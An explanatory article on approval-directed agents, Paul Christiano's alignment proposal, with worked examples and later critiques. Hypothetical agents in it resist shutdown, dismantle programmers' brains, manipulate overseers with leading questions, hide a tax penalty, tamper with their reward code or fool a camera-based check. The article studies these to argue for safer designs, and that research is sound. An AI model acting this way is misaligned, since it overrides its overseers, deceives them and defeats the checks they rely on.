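# Approval-directed agents: choosing actions by an overseer's predicted approval

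## What an approval-directed agent is

An approval-directed agent is an artificial agent that estimates how highly a particular person would rate each possible action after thinking it over, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed the design in *Approval directed agents*, an essay of December 2014. Most earlier writers on the safety of advanced AI had assumed a goal-directed machine, one that works to bring about some state of the world, and had asked how to give it acceptable goals. Christiano suggested replacing the goal with predictions of a human judge's approval.

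Christiano's essay describes an agent, Arthur, that works for a human overseer, Hugh. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. The rating is hypothetical, so Hugh can be absent while Arthur, or a hundred such agents, predict his ratings. Arthur doesn't have to simulate Hugh's brain to do this. It can take shortcuts, just as a goal-directed agent predicts the effects of its actions without simulating the universe.

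Write V(a) for how good Hugh would judge action a to be, upon reflection. The rule is then

chosen action = argmaxₐ V(a)

where argmaxₐ picks out the action a that makes the quantity largest. Arthur seldom knows V(a) exactly, so in practice it maximises the expected value, E[V(a)], over its uncertainty about Hugh's answer. A goal-directed agent uses a function U that scores outcomes:

chosen action = argmaxₐ E[U(outcome) | a]

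Both agents search through actions and maximise something, but they differ in who forecasts the consequences. The goal-directed agent forecasts what will follow from an action and scores the forecast with U. In the approval-directed case, Hugh forecasts the consequences as part of judging the action, and Arthur only has to predict Hugh's judgement.

Suppose, as an idealisation, that Hugh rates every action by the results he expects from it, so that V(a) = E_Hugh[U_Hugh(outcome) | a]. If Hugh also had all of Arthur's information and reasoned equally well, and if the designer's U matched what Hugh cares about, the two rules would select the same action. They can select different actions when Arthur knows something Hugh would not work out, or when the designer's U leaves out something Hugh values. In chess, a goal-directed Arthur plays the move it expects to win, and an approval-directed Arthur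 plays the move that Hugh would think best after long study. Christiano accepts that decisions can only be as good as whichever of Hugh and Arthur is weaker allows. He hopes to improve Hugh's judgment by granting the hypothetical Hugh computers, assistants, hindsight and a great deal of time.

### One email, three agents

Suppose Hugh runs a small design studio, and a client is six weeks late in paying an invoice. Arthur handles the correspondence and could send one of three messages tonight. The first is a false claim that Hugh's lawyers have started proceedings. The second is a polite reminder with the purchase order number, which Arthur found in an old thread. The client's accounts department needs that number before it can release the money. The third is the two-line, mostly apologetic note Hugh always writes.

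| Message | Chance of payment by Friday | Rating Hugh would give on reflection | Chance that Hugh would write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False legal threat | 70% | 0.05 | 1% |
| Reminder with order number | 55% | 0.90 | 9% |
| Apologetic note | 35% | 0.60 | 90% |

If an agent's U is 1 when the money arrives by Friday and 0 otherwise, it sends the threat. An agent that maximises predicted approval sends the reminder. An agent that imitates Hugh sends the apologetic note, because Hugh would most likely send it.

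The designer of the first agent could repair U by adding penalties for lies and lost clients, and with a complete enough U that agent would also choose the reminder. The approval-directed agent doesn't need a list of penalties, provided that Hugh would think of these problems when he read the message and Arthur can predict that he would. It does better than the imitator because people can recognise good work that they would not have produced themselves. Hugh would never have searched the old thread, but he immediately sees why the order number is useful.

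*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes both targets: doing what a trusted human would have done, given time to think, and doing what that human would have approved of, given time to consider. The two probably differ less when the imitated human has more time; for example, Hugh might have found the order number himself if he'd had a free afternoon.

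Arthur might instead think there is a 30% chance that Hugh agreed by telephone to a later payment date. If Hugh did, the reminder would embarrass him and he would rate it 0.1, so its expected rating falls to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If Hugh would give 0.75 to "hold the message and ask me in the morning" whether or not he had made the agreement, Arthur holds the message and asks, because that option now has the higher expected rating.

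That result depends on Hugh spreading his ratings sensibly over the scale. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the action that is actually best and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Christiano recommends two remedies. Hugh can reward the action that was best given what Arthur knew, so that crossing earns a high rating only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe. He can also make his ratings reflect how much is at stake. If he gives 0 for a collapse, 1 for a safe crossing and, say, 0.995 for needless caution, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but staying off has a higher one, so Arthur stays off.

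### The act-based family

Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents and imitators with a third design, the narrow value learner. He called all three act-based agents, a name he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A narrow value learner infers what its user wants in the current task and acts on that. In the email case, it would infer from Hugh's past behavior that he wants the invoice paid and the client kept, without any theory of what he wants from life. It would probably send the reminder too, but without estimating a rating.

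All these agents serve the user's short-term, instrumental preferences, meaning preferences about the next step more than about final ends. These preferences are short-term in that V(a) is a judgement of one action, made now. Hugh can still consider distant consequences when making it, because Christiano tells him to rate a above b if he expects a to have better consequences, and sets no time limit on them. If Hugh would approve of Arthur spending tonight on backups that will matter only if a disk fails in three years, Arthur makes the backups.

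An approval-directed agent like Arthur maximises the rating of each action separately, first V(a₁), then V(a₂), and so on. An agent that maximised the total V(a₁) + V(a₂) + … would accept a low rating now to get higher ones later, for instance by doing something Hugh dislikes that makes him easier to please. Future consequences affect Arthur's choice only to the extent that Hugh would care about them when rating the current action.

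### How much reflection

V(a) depends on how long Hugh thinks, what he knows and who helps him. In 2014 Christiano gave a version for a system that can answer questions in ordinary language. The system estimates how good Hugh would rate the action, from 0 to 1, if he understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide. Christiano preferred a few hours to a very long time because long reflection might change Hugh. After a thousand years of thinking, Hugh could have stopped caring about the world he started from, or come to believe that he lives in a simulation.

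In *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano says that how much Hugh needs to reflect depends on what Arthur knows. In his example, Arthur must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Hugh might discover which one with enough reflection, but to guide Arthur he only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given Arthur's evidence and the time Arthur has to think. As long as Hugh uses at least that much evidence and thought, Arthur does as well by predicting Hugh's conclusion as by predicting where the diamond is. It may still be hard for Hugh to match Arthur's evidence and thought.

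Christiano says a formal definition would still require precise accounts of "the operator" and "upon reflection". He treats both as open problems that designers of goal-directed agents also face.

### Abstract, predicted and reported approval

The word "approval" covers three quantities, and an argument that is sound for one of them can fail for another.

Abstract approval is V(a), the judgement Hugh would reach under the stated conditions. It has a definite value even if nobody asks him. Predicted approval is the numerical estimate of V(a) that a model inside Arthur produces. Reported approval is what Hugh types or clicks when asked.

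The reminder with the order number has an abstract approval of 0.90. Arthur's model predicts 0.82, an ordinary error given that it is based on few invoices. Hugh glances at his phone between two meetings, hastily takes the order number for a mistake, and enters 0.3. Ignorance, deception, or someone else's access to the rating form could also make the reported approval differ from the abstract value.

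Arthur has only predicted approval to go on when choosing an action. A designer who trains the predictor on ratings has only reported approval to train it with. Both stand in for abstract approval, which is what the designer wants. A predictor that learns from Hugh's hurried ratings may become very good at forecasting hurried ratings, and a sufficiently good one would predict a rating of 0.3 for the reminder.

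The original essay already contains this shift from abstract approval to reported approval. Christiano distinguishes "reported approval" from "real approval" and sketches a version of Arthur that learns from examples. Hugh can at any time enter a value for any action at any past moment, and Arthur takes the action for which it expects the highest value, assuming Hugh enters one. Christiano writes that a clever enough Arthur eventually learns that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh will later enter, and at that point reported approval has become the target. He was less comfortable with this version than with the version that uses a plain-language question, and said he would not want to use it where the stakes were high.

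### The texts

Taylor and colleagues point to TAMER, a framework that W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, as a practical forerunner of the idea. In TAMER, a human scores a learning system's behaviour, and the system pursues that approval only over the short term.

Christiano's essay appeared on 1 December 2014. His *Abstract approval-direction* followed about a year later, on 28 November 2015 according to Taylor and colleagues' reference list. In it he compares maximising V with maximising a well-chosen U, and mostly sets aside the question of how anyone would obtain ratings so that the comparison with existing theoretical work is fair.

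He takes up that practical question in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, which gives a training procedure built on two learning algorithms, A and B:

1. A proposes an action, encoded as a string of bits. Ninety-nine times in a hundred the system simply carries it out.
2. The hundredth time, B either lets the proposal pass or challenges it. If B lets it pass, the system carries out the action and B scores 0.
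3. If B challenges, a human operator examines the proposal. She may call on any number of further agents of the same kind, set so that B checks every one of their actions.
4. She gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the quality of the proposal, and B a score of +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate.
5. The system drops the proposal without acting on it and asks A for another.

A receives a score only when the operator reviews its proposal, so training pushes it towards actions she would score highly if she reviewed them. The system never carries out the proposals she scores, so she has no results to look at and rates each action from its description and whatever her assistants can tell her. Christiano stressed that this could be coded at the time, though he expected it to perform worse than the best existing methods in most domains.

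The 2014 essay reached a wider readership in November 2018, when it reappeared on the forum LessWrong as part of *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence of Christiano's posts on strengthening an overseer by letting it consult copies of assistants it has already trained. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano originally thought that a black-box search, which tries out many possible agents and keeps those that behave well, probably could not produce an approval-directed agent. The republished version made one important change, adding a note that withdrew this conclusion. Christiano now thought that both such a search and stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, probably could.

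## The case for scoring actions instead of outcomes

Christiano argues for approval-direction mainly on the grounds that it leaves the designer less to settle before switching the machine on. The designer of a goal-directed agent has to write a U that stays acceptable in every situation the agent might bring about, whereas an approval-directed agent only needs ratings of the actions available to it now. Christiano thinks this makes the overseer's task easier, lets the designer revise more choices later, leads the agent to accept correction, and limits the damage when something goes wrong. Each of these benefits depends on a premise about Hugh or Arthur, and some premises are much easier to accept than others.

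### Judging a future and judging an action

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for specifying what is good by describing how to find it out. For example, a designer might tell a machine to bring about whatever people would want after thinking properly, instead of giving it a list of values. In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano says that the most credible proposals for giving a powerful agent a goal are all of this kind. He also thinks they have a practical difficulty, because somebody, at least in principle, has to evaluate outcomes, and the outcome of a powerful agent's actions may be the entire future. That future could last billions of years and be very strange to us. *Abstract approval-direction* argues that people would have to learn more than humanity yet knows, become radically different and wiser, and resolve every outstanding question about what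 they value in order to judge it.

Rating an action takes much less knowledge than rating an outcome. Hugh needs to know everything Arthur knows, and nothing more. To see why more knowledge wouldn't help, suppose one of two boxes holds a diamond. Arthur has weighed them on a kitchen scale, found box A slightly heavier, and concluded that A has an 80% chance of holding the diamond.

| Overseer | How he would rate opening A and B | Expected ratings of A and B | Arthur opens |
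|---|---|---|---|
| Hugh reflects until he knows where the diamond is | 1 for the right box, 0 for the other | 0.8 and 0.2 | A |
| Hugh has the scale reading and nothing else | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | A |
| Hugh hasn't seen the reading and has a hunch about B | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 | B |

The all-knowing Hugh helps Arthur no more than the Hugh who has only read the scale, because Arthur can't tell which box the all-knowing Hugh would name. Arthur finds the diamond 80% of the time with either of them and 20% of the time with the third Hugh.

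The first two rows agree for a general reason. Let p be Arthur's probability that the diamond is in A, and let q be the probability Hugh would reach from Arthur's evidence plus anything else he discovers. If Arthur considers Hugh's reasoning sound, then

E[q] = p

If Arthur expected Hugh's estimate to be higher on average, it would already have a reason to raise its own. Further reflection pushes q towards 0 or 1 but doesn't change the average, so the same box keeps the higher expected rating. The equality can fail when Hugh lacks some of Arthur's evidence, as in the third row. The argument therefore holds only if the overseer can match Arthur's evidence and thought. This is easy with a kitchen scale, but gets harder as Arthur learns more than Hugh can follow.

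Hugh can't rate actions with consequences far in the future without some view about that future. If Arthur proposed a plan that would settle how people live for centuries, Hugh wouldn't have to foresee more than Arthur does, but he would have to decide how much he values what Arthur foresees. He can also give his highest rating to postponing the decision. A goal-directed agent with a finished U would postpone it only if U favoured delay.

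Christiano argues that because the reflection required is modest, people can actually do it, with help from existing AI systems, and train an agent on the answers. He makes a similar argument about inferring values from human behaviour. An approval-directed agent may need only people's preferences about how AI systems should behave. These can be much rougher than what the designer of a goal-directed agent must infer, which is the preferences people would have over whole worlds without their present limitations.

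He keeps the ambition behind indirect normativity. He plans to start with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthen both together, and he expects this to eventually achieve what the more ambitious proposals aimed for. For that to happen, the early overseers must approve of handing over to more capable ones and must be able to recognise which changes are improvements.

Short reflection also reduces the danger that Hugh's priorities change while he thinks. Christiano considers this danger especially severe for his own earlier formal scheme for indirect normativity, which called for an outlandish amount of reflection. He worries much less about what he would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. His conclusions would be easier to predict, and unexpected lines of thought would have less time to develop.

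The two benefits come into conflict as Arthur improves. Hugh can stop reflecting after a few hours only if that is long enough to match what Arthur knows, and a more capable Arthur requires longer and stranger reflection. Christiano proposes lengthening the reflection gradually, because small changes are more predictable and Hugh can make each one with help from the assistants he already has.

### Choices the designer can revise

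A rational agent that wants X generally wants to keep wanting X, since it would bring about less X if its goal changed. If its designer chose the wrong goal, the agent might therefore never correct the mistake. Christiano thinks the same can happen with less obvious parts of the design, such as the agent's prior (its beliefs before seeing any evidence), its treatment of infinite quantities, and its decision theory. The decision theory is the agent's rule for how a choice bears on what follows, which matters when, for example, other agents can predict the choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had built much of its research agenda around questions like these. According to Christiano, one motive was that nobody can prove that a system rationally pursues our goals without first knowing what it means to pursue a goal rationally.

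Suppose a stranger writes to Hugh's studio and promises it £10¹⁵ if Arthur transfers £5,000 tonight. Arthur gives the promise one chance in a billion of being true. If its U adds up the studio's money, the expected gain is 10⁻⁹ × £10¹⁵ = £1,000,000, so Arthur pays. Philosophers call this kind of case Pascal's mugging and disagree about what is wrong with the calculation. An approval-directed Arthur keeps the money because it predicts that Hugh would rate the transfer close to 0. It doesn't need to know what is wrong with the calculation, and Hugh may not know either.

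The same reasoning applies to changes to the agent itself. A goal-directed agent with a bad prior might try to ensure that future AI systems used that prior too. Arthur would instead build whatever successor Hugh approved of, and would look for flaws in its own design if Hugh rated the search highly. It could even replace Hugh with a wiser overseer if Hugh approved. The designer also doesn't need a theory of how a mind relates to what it runs on to stop Arthur from damaging its own hardware, because Hugh would disapprove of the damage.

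All this assumes that Hugh can see that an action is bad. Christiano limits the claim to "recognizably repugnant consequences", which the stranger's offer has. But if Arthur's prior made him trust small surveys slightly too much, his market reports would still look reasonable, so Hugh would have no reason to mark them down and the flaw would persist. Arthur at least wouldn't defend it, so anyone who noticed it later could correct it.

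Arthur also needs a prior and a decision rule to work out E[V(a)]. Christiano accepts that the procedure for maximising V might contain an implicit prior and might be organised internally much like a goal-directed agent. He doubts that mistakes in this procedure would matter much, because any bad action they led to would score badly. To matter much, a mistake would have to cause irreversible trouble inside the agent while it was choosing a single action.

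As an example of such trouble, he suggested that someone might make Arthur forget a critical fact by threatening the part of it that manages memory, running many copies of that part in settings that reward forgetting. He didn't take extortion very seriously as a threat to the agent's overall behaviour, and he took this internal version even less seriously.

### Shutdown and the user's brain

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, shutdown and oversight. Goal-directed agents always have a reason to resist them. In an earlier paper that Christiano cites, Steve Omohundro argued that almost all systems would protect their goals from modification. Designers who accept his argument have to find a way to remove the incentive to resist.

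Suppose Arthur is halfway through sorting ten years of the studio's accounts when Hugh firmly tells it to turn off. Arthur believes, perhaps correctly, that carrying on would serve Hugh better. If its U measured only how well the accounts were sorted, it would carry on. An approval-directed Arthur would compare the ratings Hugh would give each action, and if those were 0.95 for stopping and 0.05 for carrying on, it would stop.

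Christiano returned to this case in *Corrigibility* (2017), where he argued that the behaviour needs no special mechanism. The agent stops because the overseer prefers that it stop, not because pressing the off button gives it new evidence about what is good or because a designer has delicately balanced its incentives. Omohundro had treated preferences about an agent's own goals as a somewhat pathological exception to his argument, but Christiano expected them to be typical, because overseers have preferences about whether their agents resist modification.

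Hugh may make exceptions. If turning off immediately would corrupt the only copy of the accounts, and Arthur knows it, Hugh might prefer that Arthur take ten seconds to finish saving and tell him why. Christiano regards this as intended behaviour, since the exceptions would depend on what Arthur actually knows. But V(a) is the judgement Hugh would reach after reflection, and he might then decide that his order was a mistake. Arthur would then disobey a real order to turn off because of a prediction about what Hugh would want on reflection. To prevent this, Hugh must, even on reflection, value obedience to his actual orders enough to accept that Arthur will sometimes obey a mistaken one.

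The second case comes from Yudkowsky and is described in *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained many alignment problems. Designers who worry that they have written the wrong U might make the agent uncertain about its U and tell it that the right answer depends on the programmers. This may not make the agent defer to them. Suppose it has two candidate goals and considers them equally likely. Acting now would serve the right goal half the time, while taking the programmers' brains apart and learning everything they contain would let it serve the right goal every time. Unless its candidate goals put enough weight on keeping the programmers alive, the agent will choose the second plan, and afterwards it will have no use for their corrections.

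An approval-directed agent instead predicts how the user would rate having his brain taken apart, and it doesn't need a subtle model of the user to do that. Christiano allows that a user might approve on reflection. The user would have to think that the agent was close to perfect, that it had enough justified confidence in its own judgement, and that the case was urgent enough to justify something so extreme. Christiano says those are exactly the conditions under which the agent really should do something drastic.

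In both cases, the agent avoids the bad action because the overseer would disapprove of it and the agent would predict this. Nearly everyone would object to the brain plan, but an overseer is less certain to object to covert manipulation. If Arthur summarizes Hugh's options for him and leaves out the one that would make Arthur unnecessary, Hugh will object only if he notices the omission or someone points it out while he reflects.

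Christiano is confident that an agent clever enough to deceive Hugh should be able to predict that Hugh would object. He argues that judging whether a described plan misleads someone is easier than inventing a strategic deception. Yudkowsky had suggested that this sense of what is easy is too human. Christiano disagreed, and added that agents should predict the overseer better as they become more intelligent, so people would see long in advance whether the predictions were good enough.

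Christiano's argument concerns an agent that considers an action precisely because it is manipulative. An agent might also arrive at a manipulative plan because it scored well, without recognizing it as manipulation, and then the agent may fail to predict the overseer's objection. Christiano also says that his discussion mostly applies to situations like those the agent met in training. In other situations the predictor itself might fail, and he grants that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against that.

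Approval-direction also leaves part of Yudkowsky's problem unsolved. Arbital describes an agent that shares its programmers' worries about it. This agent would suspect that even its formula for learning from them was wrong in a way it couldn't handle by averaging over its uncertainty, so it would let them watch and correct it. Arthur averages over its uncertainty and takes the action with the highest E[V(a)]. If it is completely certain of a mistaken model of Hugh, that rule gives it no reason to hesitate.

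In 2015, Christiano believed that approval-direction produces the right conservative behaviour, but he shared the feeling that it leaves open a question about "responsible self-doubt", or how a reasoner recognises that its own reasoning may be flawed and acts cautiously as a result. He admitted that the design "just defers the problem to the human overseer." He thought the philosophical question was somewhat promising but didn't make it a priority.

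His 2014 essay does contain a partial remedy. When the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows what Hugh wants. An Arthur that has learned to do this will also ask when it is confident but wrong, as long as it can tell that the stakes are high.

### How ratings should reflect risk

Arthur's caution also depends on how Hugh rates actions. If Arthur always knew what rating Hugh would give, Hugh could give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, and Arthur would take the best action. But Arthur is usually uncertain, so the values in between matter. Under this all-or-nothing scheme, Arthur would cross the bridge in the bridge case, where the chance of collapse is 1%.

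Suppose Hugh instead gives 0 to a collapse, 1 to a safe crossing and some value w to waiting. If p is the probability of collapse, crossing has an expected rating of 1 − p, so Arthur crosses only when

1 − p > w

Hugh's choice of w determines how much risk Arthur will accept. At w = 0.999, Arthur waits unless the chance of collapse is below 1 in 1,000.

Hugh can work out w from what is at stake. Let u stand for how good each result is:

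w = (u_wait − u_collapse) / (u_safe − u_collapse)

If waiting wastes one hour and a collapse is as bad as wasting 1,000 hours, then w = (−1 + 1,000) / (0 + 1,000) = 0.999. When the stakes are much higher, the ratings are closer together near the top of the scale. Suppose a collapse is as bad as wasting a million hours and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. Crossing then loses the equivalent of 100 hours on average and waiting loses one, so crossing is a serious mistake. But the expected ratings are 0.9999 for crossing and 0.999999 for waiting. If Arthur overestimates the rating of crossing by even 0.001, it drives onto the bridge.

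Christiano's other remedy avoids this problem. If Hugh judges each action by what Arthur knew when it chose, he can give 1 to waiting and 0 to crossing, and an error of 0.001 no longer matters. But Hugh has to know what Arthur knew. If Hugh happens to know that the bridge is sound, he must set that knowledge aside and ask whether an agent that saw a 1% chance of collapse should have crossed. Christiano advises that Hugh should probably use both methods. He adds that this becomes easier when Hugh can follow Arthur's reasoning and see which possibilities Arthur is considering.

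### When the ratings are slightly wrong

Christiano expects approval-directed agents to "fail gracefully". In his example, Hugh is so apathetic that he evaluates every proposal only superficially, and Arthur, predicting Hugh's ratings, works half-heartedly. In the case of the unpaid invoice, Arthur might send any message that looked passable at a glance. It wouldn't aggressively pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values, and Hugh would soon notice the poor work unless he had approved of actions that hid it. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong U has a reason to hide the error, because Hugh would correct U if he found out.

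Carelessness does this little harm only if it doesn't favour harmful actions. Suppose Hugh skims the three messages and gives the apologetic note 0.5, the reminder 0.6 and the false legal threat 0.7, because the threat sounds the most professional. Even if Arthur predicts these scores perfectly, it sends the threat. An agent that searched through thousands of messages would tend to find the ones Hugh overrates most when he skims.

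Christiano is similarly reassuring about other mistakes. If Arthur turns out to be more intelligent than Hugh expected, it can't use all its intelligence to devise excellent plans, and Hugh can fix this by trial and error. If Arthur misunderstands Hugh in a straightforward way, it becomes inert. Even a fairly weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to approve of actions that get him candy and disapprove of actions that take control away from him. For deeper misunderstandings, Hugh can approve of Arthur's decision to consult him.

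Christiano considers more carefully the possibility that the designer specifies the wrong overseer altogether. If that overseer were a rational being with its own aims, it would approve of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the problem and fix it. Arthur would then be deceiving Hugh from the start. He thinks this is unlikely, because a botched description of Hugh probably wouldn't happen to describe another intelligence at Hugh's level.

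He put the general claim more strongly in Arbital's *Act based agents*, arguing that an agent needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of it killing the user. He pictured the possible interpretations of human preferences as a landscape, with a large crater of good-enough interpretations around the right one. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will follow the rule "ask the user what to do, and don't manipulate them", and the user's answers will eventually lead it to the right interpretation.

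In *Corrigibility*, Christiano extended this to agents that build other agents. An ordinary agent with a distorted copy of Hugh's preferences would build successors with the same distortion. A corrigible agent would try to give its successors Hugh's real preferences, because it can infer even from an approximate model of Hugh that he would want the approximation to improve. Christiano compares the usual picture of alignment to walking along a balance beam, and his own to walking along the bottom of a ravine. He grants that some small changes to a mind would still break its alignment, so designers have to build agents for which such changes are unlikely.

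Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, questions whether it is enough for an agent to start inside the basin of attraction. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), he treats the overseer and the corrigible agent as a single agent, whose values may be a distorted version of what the overseer really values. If the overseer gave too much weight to a contemporary ideology, avoided arguments against his moral beliefs, or surrounded himself with advisers who reinforced them, Arthur would faithfully help him do so.

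Dai argues that the overseer and agent would end up with good values only if human values had a broad basin of attraction of their own, meaning that people who start with distorted values correct them over time. But if such a basin exists, an agent that tried to learn human values directly could also start from an approximation and correct its errors. Christiano's argument would then give approval-direction no special advantage.

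One commenter on Dai's essay argued that corrigibility at least reduces the danger of locking in the wrong values, because the agent doesn't commit to its best guess about them. Someone replied that the overseer's bad habits of thought could lock them in just as well. If designers could inspect what a value-learning agent had learned, they might even notice the danger sooner. The exchange also weakens the argument from minimal commitment, because although Arthur may hold no fixed values, it depends on Hugh's willingness to revise his.

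Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, raises a different objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He doubts that people and agents can keep finding and correcting the agent's errors for long enough. He compares the task to designing a cargo ship to survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. They will quickly find and fix every leak that shows on the lake. After that they learn nothing more from testing, and the ship's survival depends on how well they understand how an ocean differs from a lake.

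In Gillen's comparison, the ocean stands for the situation of an agent that has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Engineers can usually remove a visible fault by training against examples of it, but they often can't tell whether they have removed the cause or only taught the agent to pass the test.

Some of the hidden faults he describes are in an imagined overseer, so they apply directly to Arthur. The imagined Hugh might stay crude while Arthur grows more intelligent, and easily lose arguments to Arthur. Arthur might consult the imagined Hugh only when it thinks he knows more than it does, and so eventually stop consulting him. Or Arthur might imagine Hugh in enough detail to know his blind spots, and could then choose actions that he would reject on reflection but whose problems he wouldn't notice. A small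 error in any of these cases wouldn't necessarily lead Arthur to ask the real Hugh for help.

Gillen grants that better methods for finding and fixing faults would improve the odds somewhat. He still thinks this path is almost certain to fail, meaning that the intended corrigibility wouldn't survive the change of conditions. He bases this estimate on imagining designs that would pass every available test and then go wrong, and he admits that the exercise can exaggerate the risk by encouraging people to invent implausible flaws. His objection applies to predicted approval, the estimate that a learned part of Arthur produces. If Arthur maximised V(a) itself, the judgement of a Hugh who had thought the matter through, it couldn't gain anything from the blind spots of a cruder Hugh.

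## The proposal to put the overseer's judgement inside the agent's planning

An agent that works for high ratings can get them by doing good work or by influencing the person who gives them. Abram Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, explained how approval-direction might remove the incentive to influence the rater. He compared it with an older remedy for a simpler problem, in which an agent tampers with the source of its own reward. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, laid the comparison out in four steps:

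1. If an agent maximises whatever its utility function will output, it will edit the function to output a higher number.
2. If it evaluates plans with the function it has now, the plan to edit the function generally scores badly, so the agent doesn't carry it out.
3. If an agent maximises a person's future evaluation, it will deceive or manipulate the person to get a high one.
4. If it evaluates plans as the person would now, the plan to brainwash the person generally scores badly, so the agent doesn't carry it out.

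### Evaluating plans with the current function

An agent is wireheading when it raises its reward signal directly instead of doing the task. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains, and forgot to eat and sleep. A program could do something similar by rewriting the code that computes its reward.

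Everitt and colleagues use a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. Suppose the world contains one diamond and three rocks, and the agent can also change the minus sign in the reward code to a plus.

| Plan | Score from the function in force at the end | Score from the current function |
|---|---|---|
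| Push in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Change the sign, then push in everything | 4 | −2 |

Write U_now for the function the agent has while it is planning, and U_end for the one it will have when the plan is complete. The two agents choose a plan p by different rules:

reward maximiser: argmaxₚ E[U_end(outcome) | p]

current-function agent: argmaxₚ E[U_now(outcome) | p]

The reward maximiser changes the sign. The other agent predicts just as accurately that the edited function would output 4, but it doesn't use that number in its calculation.

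Demski calls agents of the second type observation-utility agents. According to Byrnes, Demski credits the idea to Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), and Dewey credits Nick Hay's 2005 work. Everitt and colleagues call the idea current-RF (reward function) optimization and also cite a 2007 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber.

They analyse when tampering is an instrumental goal, meaning something the agent can bring about that would increase its reward. They draw a diagram in which arrows show causal influence between the agent's decisions, the state of the world and the reward. Changing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to the reward. Scoring outcomes with U_now removes the path by which editing the function directly raises the score.

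A change to the agent's goal can still matter through its later actions, which gives the agent the usual reason to protect its present goal. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that avoids its user to preserve its initial reward function. They count blocking legitimate updates as tampering too, so the remedy can replace one kind of tampering with another.

The remedy also fails if the current function gets false information. In Demski's example, designers train a system to recognise successful bridge-building from camera images. The system can then get a high score by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera, without editing any code. The designers could add the video trick to the training data as a negative example, but they can't foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the recogniser stays fixed. Demski concludes that changing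 how the system gets its feedback is better than adding patches.

### From a function to a person

Demski calls an agent's editing of its reward the easy problem of wireheading. The hard problem appears when the designer can't write down what Hugh wants, and instead makes the agent uncertain about its utility function and lets it learn from Hugh. Such an agent may leave its own code alone, but it still needs some definition of how much Hugh likes a plan, and Demski says such definitions can usually be manipulated.

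A design by Dewey shows how this can happen. *Value learners & wireheading* describes it as an agent that has a probability distribution over utility functions and updates it as it acts and observes. The agent scores each possible future using the distribution it would have if that future came about.

Suppose Arthur thinks Hugh is equally likely to want full accounts or a short summary. Arthur can write a perfect summary, worth 1 if Hugh wants one, but its full accounts would be worth only 0.6 if he wants those. The wrong document is worth 0. If Arthur asks a neutral question, Hugh answers truthfully. If it asks a leading question, Hugh always says "summary" when he wants a summary, and says it 80% of the time when he wants full accounts. Arthur updates as if every answer were truthful.

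| Question | Expected score if Hugh's answer defines what he wants | Expected score by what Hugh wants now |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Leading | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.56 |

If Arthur scores actions by Hugh's answers, it asks the leading question. A better updating rule would give little weight to an answer that Arthur had prompted, but the designer would have to anticipate every way Arthur could influence Hugh's answers.

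An approval-directed Arthur would choose which question to ask based on Hugh's present judgement of that choice. Even without a theory of evidence, Hugh can dislike being steered towards the answer that makes less work for Arthur.

The same applies to outright deception. Suppose Arthur has missed a tax deadline and the studio owes a £400 penalty. Arthur can tell Hugh, or it can pay the penalty from an account he seldom checks and report that everything is in order.

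| Plan | Rating Hugh would enter next month | Rating Hugh would give the full plan now |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Hugh and appeal | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Hide the penalty | 0.90 | 0.02 |

Arthur hides the penalty if it maximises next month's rating, but tells Hugh if it uses his present judgement, because the present Hugh judges before anyone has misled him and sees a description that includes the concealment. If Arthur described its plan as "pay an outstanding bill and send Hugh a short report", the present Hugh might also give it 0.9. Asking for the judgement early therefore protects Hugh only if he can see what the plan involves.

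People, unlike simple utility functions, can value being open to revision, which helps the proposal. The function "diamonds minus rocks" places no value on such openness, so an agent guided by it may avoid its user. Hugh may well want to hear arguments that would change his mind. If he does, he will give a low rating to any plan to keep them from him, so Arthur won't protect Hugh's current opinions the way the grid-world agent protects its current function. This wouldn't help the overseer in Wei Dai's objection, who avoids such arguments.

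### Replacing the human with a model

Demski leaves open how to trust the learned model of human evaluation and how an approval-directed agent can compete with systems that plan ahead.

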